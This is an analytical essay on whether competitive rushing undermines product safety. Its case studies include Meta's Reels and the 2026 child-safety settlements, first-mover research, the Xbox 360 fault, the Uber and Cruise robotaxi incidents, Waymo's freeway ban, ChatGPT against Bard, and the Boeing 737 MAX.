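Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, told the BBC that the company launched Instagram Reels without sufficient safeguards. The BBC's report, reprinted by MyJoyOnline, drew on more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders from social media companies. According to an internal study Motyl provided, bullying and harassment were 75% more common in comments on Reels than in comments on the main Instagram feed, hate speech was 19% more common, and violence and incitement were 7% more common.

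A 75% difference could mean, for example, that seven comments in every thousand were bullying on Reels, compared with four in the main feed. The percentages do not show how common such comments were, or how much of the difference was due to poor safeguards rather than the nature of the product. People may be ruder to strangers than to friends, and Reels consists of videos by strangers, so even a carefully prepared Reels might have had more bullying than the main feed.

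Staffing is more direct evidence of Meta's priorities. A former senior employee said the company assigned 700 people to expand Reels while refusing safety teams' requests for two child protection specialists and ten election protection specialists. Motyl added that safety staff could introduce a new protection only if the teams that ran Reels agreed. Those teams had a reason to refuse, because hostile content attracts more reactions.

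Reels also inherited some of its risks from Instagram. The guide for parents and teachers by Our Safer Schools (2020) explained at the launch that users could be as young as 13 and that anyone could watch a teenager's Reels if the account was public. These settings are not evidence that Instagram skipped a check, because it had already chosen them for its own reasons, but a hurried team could easily have kept them without asking whether they suited a feature designed to show videos to strangers.

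An engineer whom the BBC calls Tim said his team had been reducing "borderline" content, meaning harmful but legal posts such as misogyny and conspiracy theories, until a senior vice-president told them to stop. Tim recalled the reasoning as "You're losing to TikTok, and therefore your stock price must suffer."

If Tim is right, Meta lowered an existing standard because of a rival, as Google did before Bard. The change affected what people saw on a platform that was already years old, so it is evidence of a race to the bottom rather than a rushed launch. The claim comes from one anonymous witness. Meta denied the whistleblowers' claims and called any suggestion that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for profit "wrong".

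Reels is an unusually clear case of a company responding to a rival, since Meta would not have built it in 2020 without TikTok. The evidence on whether Meta cut back its checks is poor. Motyl's judgement that the safeguards were insufficient is informed, but neither he nor the documents from the antitrust trial identify a test that Meta had planned and then skipped.

### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

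Thousands of lawsuits accuse social media companies of designing products that addict children. In the first to reach a jury, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded $6 million to a young woman known as KGM. Meta's share was $4.2 million, and Google, which owns YouTube, was responsible for $1.8 million, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported, and Meta is appealing.

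New Mexico sued Meta separately for endangering children. Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) reports that the state won a $375 million penalty and then another $567 million. The judge also ordered limits on how long minors can use the apps and restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots. Meta is challenging these judgments too.

The largest case opened in a federal court in Oakland, California, on August 18, with four states representing a group of 29. Meta settled eight days later, agreeing to pay up to $18 billion. Many reports give $17 billion because they leave out a separate deal with Texas. Meta will pay $12.7 billion of the total over ten years, and the rest depends on what its competitors do. The total includes $459 million for old privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, so not all of it concerns children. The judge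 approved the main agreement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

In the autumn, Meta also settled with two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., whose test case was about to begin in Los Angeles. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that Snap, the maker of Snapchat, also settled on November 2. In a separate case in October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that the jury in that case had found that Meta misled Facebook users about data privacy and hate speech. Meta said it would appeal.

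### What the Oakland witnesses described

The states' complaint was that Meta designed infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, "like" counts and filters that alter a person's appearance to exploit adolescents, knew of the harm from its own research and hid it. California's lawyer summed up the business as "hook", "hold", "harvest" and "hide". These allegations do not depend on when Meta launched its products or features.

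Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had consistently put profit before safety. Free Press Journal's *'Safety Was An Afterthought'* (2026) reports his claim that Instagram took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13, who are not supposed to have accounts. Meta rejected the allegations. Béjar worked on safety there from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021, so he saw the company before and after TikTok reached the United States.

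The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature he had publicly promoted. An internal document showed that only 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). A lack of time for testing could explain why a company releases a safety feature that few people use, but not why it keeps promoting the feature after seeing the figures.

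Mosseri may not have known everything his staff knew. *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* (Bell, 2026) reports his reaction to evidence that employees had limited the data he saw on teenagers' safety. He also testified that Meta's lawyers had changed a report on teenage safety but denied that this was a cover-up, according to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to* (2026). If warnings did not reach him, Instagram had the weakness that Barkett and colleagues see in AI companies, and if they did, the states' accusation of concealment is more plausible. The settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide between these explanations, and Zuckerberg never testified.

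### Launch haste and competition for attention

More time before launch would probably have made Buzz and Facebook Live safer, but it would not have helped with autoplay, which is meant to keep people watching and so needs a different remedy.

Google would probably never have built Buzz without rivals. Autoplay would have been profitable for Meta even without them, because Meta sells advertisements and earns more the longer people stay. The FTC argued that Meta had held a monopoly since 2011. Judge Boasberg rejected the claim that it holds one now but left open whether it once did. If it did, Meta developed some of its most criticised features when it had relatively little to fear from competitors.

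Rivalry can still make such features harder to give up. In an experiment for the antitrust case, List paid people $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. To see which apps they used as substitutes, he compared each app's share of the freed time with its earlier share of their time. A ratio of 1 would mean that an app gained time only in proportion to its earlier use. Among those paid to use Instagram less, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube and 2.4 for Facebook. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered this the best single piece of evidence about what people use in place of Meta's apps.

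The same result suggests what would happen if Instagram alone became less absorbing. Some of its users would go for a walk, but many would open TikTok. Meta would lose the advertising revenue, and a teenager who swapped one endless feed for another might be no better off. (List paid people to leave, whereas a redesign would make them less keen to stay, so the effects may differ.)

The settlement addresses this problem. Meta agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and to block them from its apps between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restrictions. It must also let them choose a feed that is not personalised. An independent auditor will check compliance. But The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the states will receive about $5.3 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar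 protections and together pay the same amount.

Meta presented its agreement as a new standard for the industry and urged both competitors to follow it. Meta keeps the $5.3 billion if they refuse. It could have wanted this condition because it expected to lose teenagers to less restricted apps, or simply because it hoped to pay less.

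## What firms gained by being first and paid for failing

A firm has good reason to hurry if being first brings a large and lasting gain and a bad launch does it little harm. The two-firm example used an invented figure for the gain, with the first to launch keeping 70% of later sales. Research has found that the real gain is often smaller and shorter-lived than managers once believed. The harm from a bad launch varies far more than the gain from being first. Microsoft paid over $1 billion to repair a faulty games console and went on selling it for years, while the driverless-taxi company Cruise never recovered from a single collision and how the company reported it.

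### Why surveys overstated the gain

By the early 1990s many studies had found that pioneers, the first firms to sell a new kind of product, kept large market shares for a long time. Most of these studies used PIMS, a database in which one person at each business described its history. Pioneers in the database held 29% of their markets on average. But 52% of the businesses called themselves pioneers, and sometimes several competitors in the same market did so.

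Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, thought such surveys went wrong in two ways. The surveys left out pioneers that had gone out of business, since these couldn't answer questions. Employees of successful companies also tended to believe their company had been first even when it hadn't. Chux disposable nappies, for example, went on sale 11 years before Pampers, which many people believe was the first brand.

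The two researchers therefore searched magazines and books for what people had written while each market was new. They covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories. In 36 categories, from chewing gum to video recorders, they could name the first seller and trace what became of it. Of these pioneers, 47% had failed, meaning their brand was no longer sold in that market. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, with failures counted as zero, and only 11% of them still led their market.

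Surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19%. Since 53% survived, the average for all pioneers is 0.53 × 19%, or about 10%. A survey that reached only the survivors would therefore report almost twice the true figure. Golder and Tellis think the remaining gap, between 19% and the roughly 30% reported in the surveys, probably arose because some firms were wrongly identified as pioneers.

The study included seven of its 36 markets because people widely credited a famous firm, such as Polaroid, with pioneering them, so the markets were not picked to make pioneers look bad. Even in those seven, 29% of the true pioneers had failed.

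There are two reasonable objections to these figures. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported a critic's view that the 47% failure rate is too high, because many start-ups disappear by selling themselves at a profit. Golder and Tellis measured market share and survival, so they can't rule this out. The other objection is about how markets are defined. Xerox started selling copiers nine years after 3M, but it sold the first plain-paper copier. If plain-paper copiers are a separate market, Xerox was a pioneer and a great success. Golder and Tellis reply that defining markets this narrowly can make every leader a pioneer, and then no evidence could count against the advantage of being first.

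The study found better results for "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. Only 8% of them failed, and their average market share was 28%. On average, they entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. The comparison overstates their advantage, because a firm has to succeed to become an early leader, but it does show that a firm can enter late and still succeed.

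The implications are less clear for a company deciding whether to test a product for another three months. Three months should seldom matter if rivals that arrive five years late can still win, but competitors now respond much faster than they used to. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter by Lieberman and Montgomery, cites a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986.

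Golder and Tellis also suggest that firms rush, even though pioneering pays so little, because a small chance of dominating a market can be worth a great deal. An 11% chance of a $10 billion prize, for instance, is worth $1.1 billion on average. Every pioneer also has the market to itself for a while. A sensible manager would still compare that 11% with the firm's chance of winning if it entered later, and managers who believed the surveys would have got this comparison wrong.

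### When an early lead lasts

In their 1988 review, Montgomery and Lieberman warned that a new technology can make the pioneer's product obsolete, and that a successful firm may be slow to adapt. A decade later, they added network effects to their list of possible sources of a pioneer's advantage. In the 2012 chapter, they advised being suspicious of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without naming what produces it in that case.

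The first firm to launch can have an advantage even when rivals can easily copy its product. Lieberman and Montgomery report a study of money market funds, which any rival can copy. On average, the first fund of each type had 29.2% of its market, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%. The first fund therefore had about 60% of the first two funds' combined share. In the two-firm example, a 60% share would be enough to make both firms launch early.

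A larger market share does not necessarily bring higher profits, however. A study that Lieberman and Montgomery cite found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for their first 12 to 14 years and less profitable afterwards. A chief executive who expects to leave in five years may still find going first worthwhile. A 1997 analysis of earlier research, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found no evidence of an advantage to going first once it set aside market share and several other doubtful features of the studies. The effect of a firm's timing is also hard to separate from that of its ability, because strong firms may be more willing to go first.

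Network effects can make a lead of a few months decisive. The textbook chapter *Competing When Network Effects Matter* gives the example of eBay, which opened its auction site in Japan five months after Yahoo. Sellers want to be where the buyers are, and the buyers were already on Yahoo. eBay never caught up and eventually left the country.

But eBay's experience in Japan may not be typical. *First in, First out* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2004) studied 45 office products and consumer durables and found that strong network effects generally shortened pioneers' survival. One possible reason is that a product few people own is of little use, so buyers wait. Network effects lengthened survival for pioneers of radically new or technologically intense products, and they helped large pioneers more than small ones.

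According to a study discussed in Lieberman and Montgomery's chapter, strong network effects protect a pioneer if each new version of a product works with the last one but competing products don't work together. They hurt the pioneer if competing products work together but new versions don't work with old ones, because customers then have to start again with every new version and may as well switch suppliers.

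A firm that rushes a launch usually gives up some quality to gain time, and a software company that launches a bad product first can't count on its customers staying. In *Quality May Not Win*, Ratchford discusses research on software markets, where network effects should be strong. Better products generally won after a short time, and Ratchford found this evidence compelling despite the theory that network effects keep better products out.

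### How Netscape lost the browser market

Netscape released its web browser, Navigator, in December 1994, eight months before Microsoft released Internet Explorer. Several of its programmers had worked on an earlier browser, Mosaic, which had made the web popular the year before, so Netscape was an early leader in Golder and Tellis's sense rather than the first entrant. By 1996 most people on the web used Navigator. In November 1998, with Navigator's share falling fast, Netscape agreed to sell itself to the internet provider AOL.

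Netscape's lead had little to protect it. Its Navigator browser and Microsoft's Internet Explorer opened the same web pages, so people didn't need to use the same browser as their friends, and switching took a few minutes. Microsoft's first versions were poor, but later ones caught up.

Microsoft also had Windows, which ran on nearly all new personal computers. It bundled Internet Explorer with Windows at no extra charge and made agreements with computer makers and internet providers that kept Navigator off many machines. In 2001 a US appeals court held that Microsoft had broken antitrust law by using some of these methods to protect its Windows monopoly.

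Because of the bundling, the case is poor evidence about timing alone. Netscape might have kept its lead against a late rival that had to win users one at a time. The case does show that a company that already reaches most customers can enter a market late and still win. Netscape's investors did well despite the defeat, because AOL agreed to buy the company for about $4.2 billion in shares. This supports the objection that a firm can lose its market and still reward its owners.

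### What the Xbox 360's fault cost Microsoft

Microsoft released the Xbox 360 games console in November 2005, a year before Sony's PlayStation 3. Many of the consoles soon stopped working and showed three flashing red lights, which players called the "red ring of death". In July 2007 Microsoft extended the warranty for this fault to three years and set aside between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion to pay for it.

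By then Microsoft had shipped 11.6 million consoles, so the charge came to between $90 and $100 per console, compared with a launch price of $299 for the cheapest model. But Microsoft went on to sell more than 84 million, over three times as many as the original Xbox, which brought the charge down to about $13 per console.

Sony eventually sold slightly more PlayStation 3s than Microsoft sold Xbox 360s, even though Microsoft launched a year earlier. But Sony had dominated the previous generation of consoles, so nearly matching its sales was a large gain for Microsoft. The head start and the PlayStation 3's high price probably both helped.

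Customers forgave the fault at least partly because Microsoft paid for it. Peter Moore, who ran the games business at the time, later said that the Xbox brand would not have survived if the company had tried to play down the problem. Money could also fix the fault. A player whose console broke got a working one back after a few weeks.

If Microsoft had delayed the console by six months and found the fault, it might have saved most of the $1 billion, but it would have lost half of its head start. Nobody knows which was worth more. A company that looked only at final sales could easily conclude that launching early had been right.

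### Uber's fatal test in Arizona

Driverless cars are a better test of what firms lose by failing, because several companies competed to build them and mistakes could kill people. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

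The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was coming. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The car relied on its operator to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

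Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording easier and that using one operator per car allowed it to run more cars. The company had no safety division. In less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, but it seldom checked in-car videos unless someone reported a problem.

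The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision as contributing factors and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Uber "unfortunately did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Arizona shared some of the responsibility because it did not oversee such tests sufficiently. The NTSB also noted that Herzberg had crossed away from a crosswalk and that drugs may have impaired her judgement.

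Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour and with two people in each car. It now kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In a simulation of the crash, software that Uber had finished by September 2018 braked in time to avoid hitting Herzberg.

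Uber could therefore have prevented the death by keeping the second operator or by first doing about six more months of work on its software. It sold its self-driving division in 2020. Prosecutors charged the car's operator but not the company.

### What Cruise told its regulators

In 2023 San Francisco became the first city where two rival companies, Waymo and Cruise, ran driverless taxis. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Cruise belonged mostly to General Motors (GM). Parker, Guerrero and Melendez (2025) recall in *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* that cars from both companies stalled at junctions and blocked emergency vehicles, but that Waymo moved cautiously while Cruise tried to expand across the country as fast as it could.

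Insiders blamed this haste on a culture that put speed before safety, according to The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023). Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated its competitor Lyft. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. About a week later, a fire engine on its way to an emergency hit one of Cruise's cars, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet while it investigated.

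On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. In January 2024 Cruise published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's response to the accident. The firm had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, but its representatives didn't mention it. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything and wait for questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with press reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. They showed journalists a shorter video that ended before the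 dragging, and did not correct the story after they learned about the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that anyone had meant to mislead them. Cruise and GM paid for the report, and the law firm did not interview the regulators. Its conclusion looks too generous in hindsight, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence the federal safety investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

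The fines were small for a company of this size. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a penalty of up to $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000. According to Understanding AI's *Kyle Vogt exits Cruise, leaving Waymo as the clear robotaxi leader*, GM lost around $2 billion on Cruise in 2022, or more than $1.5 million every seven hours on average.

Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more. The DMV suspended its driverless permit on October 24, and two days later the company took its driverless cars off the road everywhere. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Vogt had left by mid-November, that nearly a dozen other executives stepped down, and that Cruise said it would lay off almost a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024 and absorbed what was left of the company in February 2025, according to the timeline in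 *Cruise Autonomous Vehicle Division*.

The closure had other causes besides the collision. Cruise was already losing a great deal of money, and GM also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. But the suspension left Waymo as the only company in the United States with a large driverless taxi service, and Cruise had lost the trust it needed to catch up.

### Waymo's safety record and its freeway ban

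Waymo faced the same competitors and, in San Francisco, the same regulators. *How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business* (Meyer, 2024) calls the contest an endurance race. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded gradually to other cities. By November 2025 it was providing more than a million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). A year later it was providing more than half a million a week nationwide (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

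According to Waymo's own analysis, cited in the same article, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo chose the method and the comparison, but the difference is large and the distance is long enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. The distance is too short to compare deaths reliably, because there is only slightly more than one death per 100 million miles on American roads. A good average can also hide a dangerous weakness in unusual situations.

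Waymo turned out to have such a weakness with freeway roadworks. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that the company first offered driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, a goal since the project began in 2009. Shortly before, California state senator Dave Cortese had accused Waymo of "risking the ultimate tragedy" in its ambition to grow as fast as it could.

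Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars drove onto closed freeway sections at least 13 times in the spring of 2026. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. Such a recall usually means a software update, so the cars can stay on the road. Waymo had issued a separate recall in May after an empty car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio.

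Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026), but the repair had not solved the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

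On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every other state too. The company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

By the end of the month, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once because they entered closed freeway lanes and once because they failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the freeway recall followed 11 such incidents and that Waymo had no final repair.

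Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He expects it to hurt Waymo's airport business most, because trips to many airports require the freeway. The ban is therefore a real penalty for Waymo, although its cars still run on city streets.

Waymo prepared for sixteen years, so its launch was hardly rushed, and no evidence has emerged that it skipped a planned test. Its return to the freeways in July is more questionable, because it came after only about two months and the same fault recurred.

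Waymo kept its safeguards and regulators' trust for longer than Uber and Cruise did under similar competition, which supports the view that management matters. But Waymo also had Alphabet's money and could afford to earn little for years. It was also lucky that the car in the next lane was Cruise's when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her across the road. Cruise's software then dragged her, and its managers left the dragging out of their account to regulators, but Cruise did not cause the first collision.

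### ChatGPT and the Gemini app

OpenAI's lead in chatbots has lasted four years. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users across its products, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

Google launched Bard, later renamed Gemini, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and over its own reviewers' objections. In October 2026, Alphabet said the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, PPC Land reported. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most weekly totals, so comparing Gemini's monthly users with ChatGPT's weekly users understates OpenAI's lead.

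The histories of OpenAI and Google don't settle whether launching first gives a lasting advantage. OpenAI has kept the lead it won in 2022, and people who have stored years of conversations in ChatGPT have some reason to stay. But Google became a strong second despite a late and widely mocked start. Like Microsoft in the 1990s, it could offer its chatbot to people who already used its other products, including the billions with Android phones. Network effects are also weaker for chatbots than for social media, because a chatbot doesn't become much more useful when a user's friends have it too.

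This suggests that Google would probably have survived a few more months of work on Bard, and that users did not punish the company for long, if at all. User numbers can't show whether either company will earn a lasting profit, which is the better measure of what being first is worth.

### Penalties before and after serious harm

Some of these penalties arrived early enough to prevent serious harm, but most did not.

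| Firm | What had already happened | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Buzz | Strangers had seen users' private contacts | A privacy order from the FTC |
| Google, Bard | An advertisement contained an error | A fall of about $100 billion in Alphabet's market value |
| Microsoft, Xbox 360 | Many consoles had broken | More than $1 billion for repairs |
| Uber | A pedestrian had died | Suspension of testing in Arizona |
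| Cruise, August 2023 | A fire engine had hit a Cruise car | A request to halve the fleet |
| Cruise, October 2023 | A car had dragged an injured pedestrian | Loss of its driverless permit in California |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Cars had entered closed freeway lanes without a reported collision | A ban from California's freeways |

Alphabet's shares fell after Google's first Bard demonstration in February 2023, before the public could use the product, but some investors may have wanted Google to move faster. In August 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its driverless fleet before anyone was badly hurt, but the remaining cars were still on the road in October, when one dragged a pedestrian and seriously injured her.

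The Waymo ban is the clearest example of a penalty for a danger that had not yet caused serious harm. California could impose it because driverless cars need a state permit and because cars in a construction zone are easy to see. Arizona had no comparable safety review in 2018. The NTSB criticised the state for this and recommended requiring companies to explain, before testing on public roads, how they would manage the risk of a crash.

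Even in California, the regulator stepped in only after vehicles had entered closed freeway sections at least 13 times, and after a recall and a repair that had not worked.

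## Whether rivalry was the cause and whether the known cases are typical

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Many critics blame Boeing's race with Airbus. There is strong evidence that a new Airbus plane led Boeing to choose the MAX's design, but much weaker evidence that Boeing then ran short of time to make it safe.

Because of the selection effect, disasters like this also give a poor idea of how often haste does harm. A few researchers have studied competition in thousands of cases and found that it makes people careless in some settings and more diligent in others.

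### How an airline's phone call changed Boeing's plans

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with new engines that were expected to be up to 15% more fuel-efficient. Boeing's competing aircraft, the 737, dated from the 1960s. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees in January 2011, "I don't think we will re-engine the 737." He thought Boeing should probably bring out a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade instead.

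That spring the head of American Airlines called the head of Boeing. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade but was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July it announced an order for 260 Airbus aircraft and promised to buy 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeings were to be 737s with new engines, which Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched the 737 MAX at the end of August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

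The committee took its account of the phone call from The New York Times, but Albaugh's remarks and the orders are on record. They show what Boeing's airliner chief expected to do before the customer threatened to leave, and few of the other cases allow such a clear comparison of plans before and after. However, Albaugh also said that Boeing had made no firm decision. Cost may have influenced the decision too, since an industry analyst estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and new engines on the old one about $3 billion.

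### Software that relied on one sensor

The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing corrected for this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

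On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times after take-off from Jakarta. The pilots fought it until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had had the same problem on its previous flight, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the system. The captain of that flight did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. On March 10, 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa with 157 people on board.

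Boeing had received several warnings. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Hours later it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful. Boeing later acknowledged that it had not redone its analysis of possible failures after changing the software that year. Of the omissions the committee documents, this omission is the most closely connected with the crashes, because a new analysis would have had to consider what the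 more powerful system would do with a false reading.

### The evidence of production pressure

The committee's Democratic majority, whose staff wrote the report, concluded that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs, protect the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. The staff had about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews to draw on.

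Senior managers on Boeing's 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called it an "excitement generator" and said that one of the team's mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 working hours from regression testing of the aircraft's electronics, which checks that changes haven't broken something that used to work. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of support for flight tests and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for a synthetic airspeed indicator, a computed speed that pilots can compare with the measured one.

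In 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf, and 39% of those who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

Much of this evidence concerns money more than time. Boeing cut the test hours to lower costs, and it rejected the airspeed indicator because of the price and because the indicator might have forced airlines to train pilots in simulators. A company without a competitor may also want to save money. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also does not establish that the missing 2,000 hours of testing would have exposed the fault in MCAS. The clock is even weaker evidence, because it counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight, and many safe projects have deadlines that managers take seriously.

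Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the 737 MAX, warned about pressure to build aircraft faster, whereas both crashes involved a flaw in the design. In June 2018, more than a year after the FAA had certified the aircraft, Pierson wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". When the two met, Pierson said that the military would halt production in such conditions. By Pierson's account, the programme head replied that the military is not a profit-making organisation.

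Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, said that Boeing was under pressure "to compete with Airbus and deliver profits for Wall Street" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Pressure from a rival and pressure from investors can have different remedies. Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, so it could have afforded more testing even while competing with Airbus. Some current and former employees told the committee that the trouble began with Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which financial managers gained influence and engineers lost it.

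### Whether five years was a rush

Geoffrey Thomas, an aviation journalist, rejects the finding of production pressure altogether. *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* (Thomas, 2020) argues that the MAX took five years, longer than any other aircraft Boeing had derived from an existing model. By Thomas's count, the 747 took three years and the 777 three and a half, though both were entirely new. Thomas argues that the engine determined the schedule, so Boeing had plenty of time for everything else. Boeing's annual profit also rose from around $3.3 billion at the launch to just above $5 billion at the first flight, which Thomas considers hard to reconcile with financial pressure.

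Thomas's article has errors of its own, including a death toll of 356, but its main point about time is consistent with the committee's dates. Boeing announced the MAX in August 2011, and the FAA certified it more than five and a half years later, in March 2017. If the engineers were waiting for an engine, they had time to consider the effects of a sensor failure.

The argument about profit is less persuasive. A company can earn record profits from old orders while worrying about losing new ones, as Boeing had reason to after American's call. A long project can also have a hurried stage. Boeing changed MCAS a year before certification, when any major new problem could have delayed the aircraft. The committee does not show that Boeing left its failure analysis unchanged for this reason, but haste is more plausible at that stage than across the five years as a whole.

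### A quick decision and a slow project

Boeing launched the 737 MAX about seven months after Albaugh's remarks, though he had not expected to build it. The decision committed the company to an old airframe with engines it was not designed for. It also gave Boeing a selling point, because airlines could move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training.

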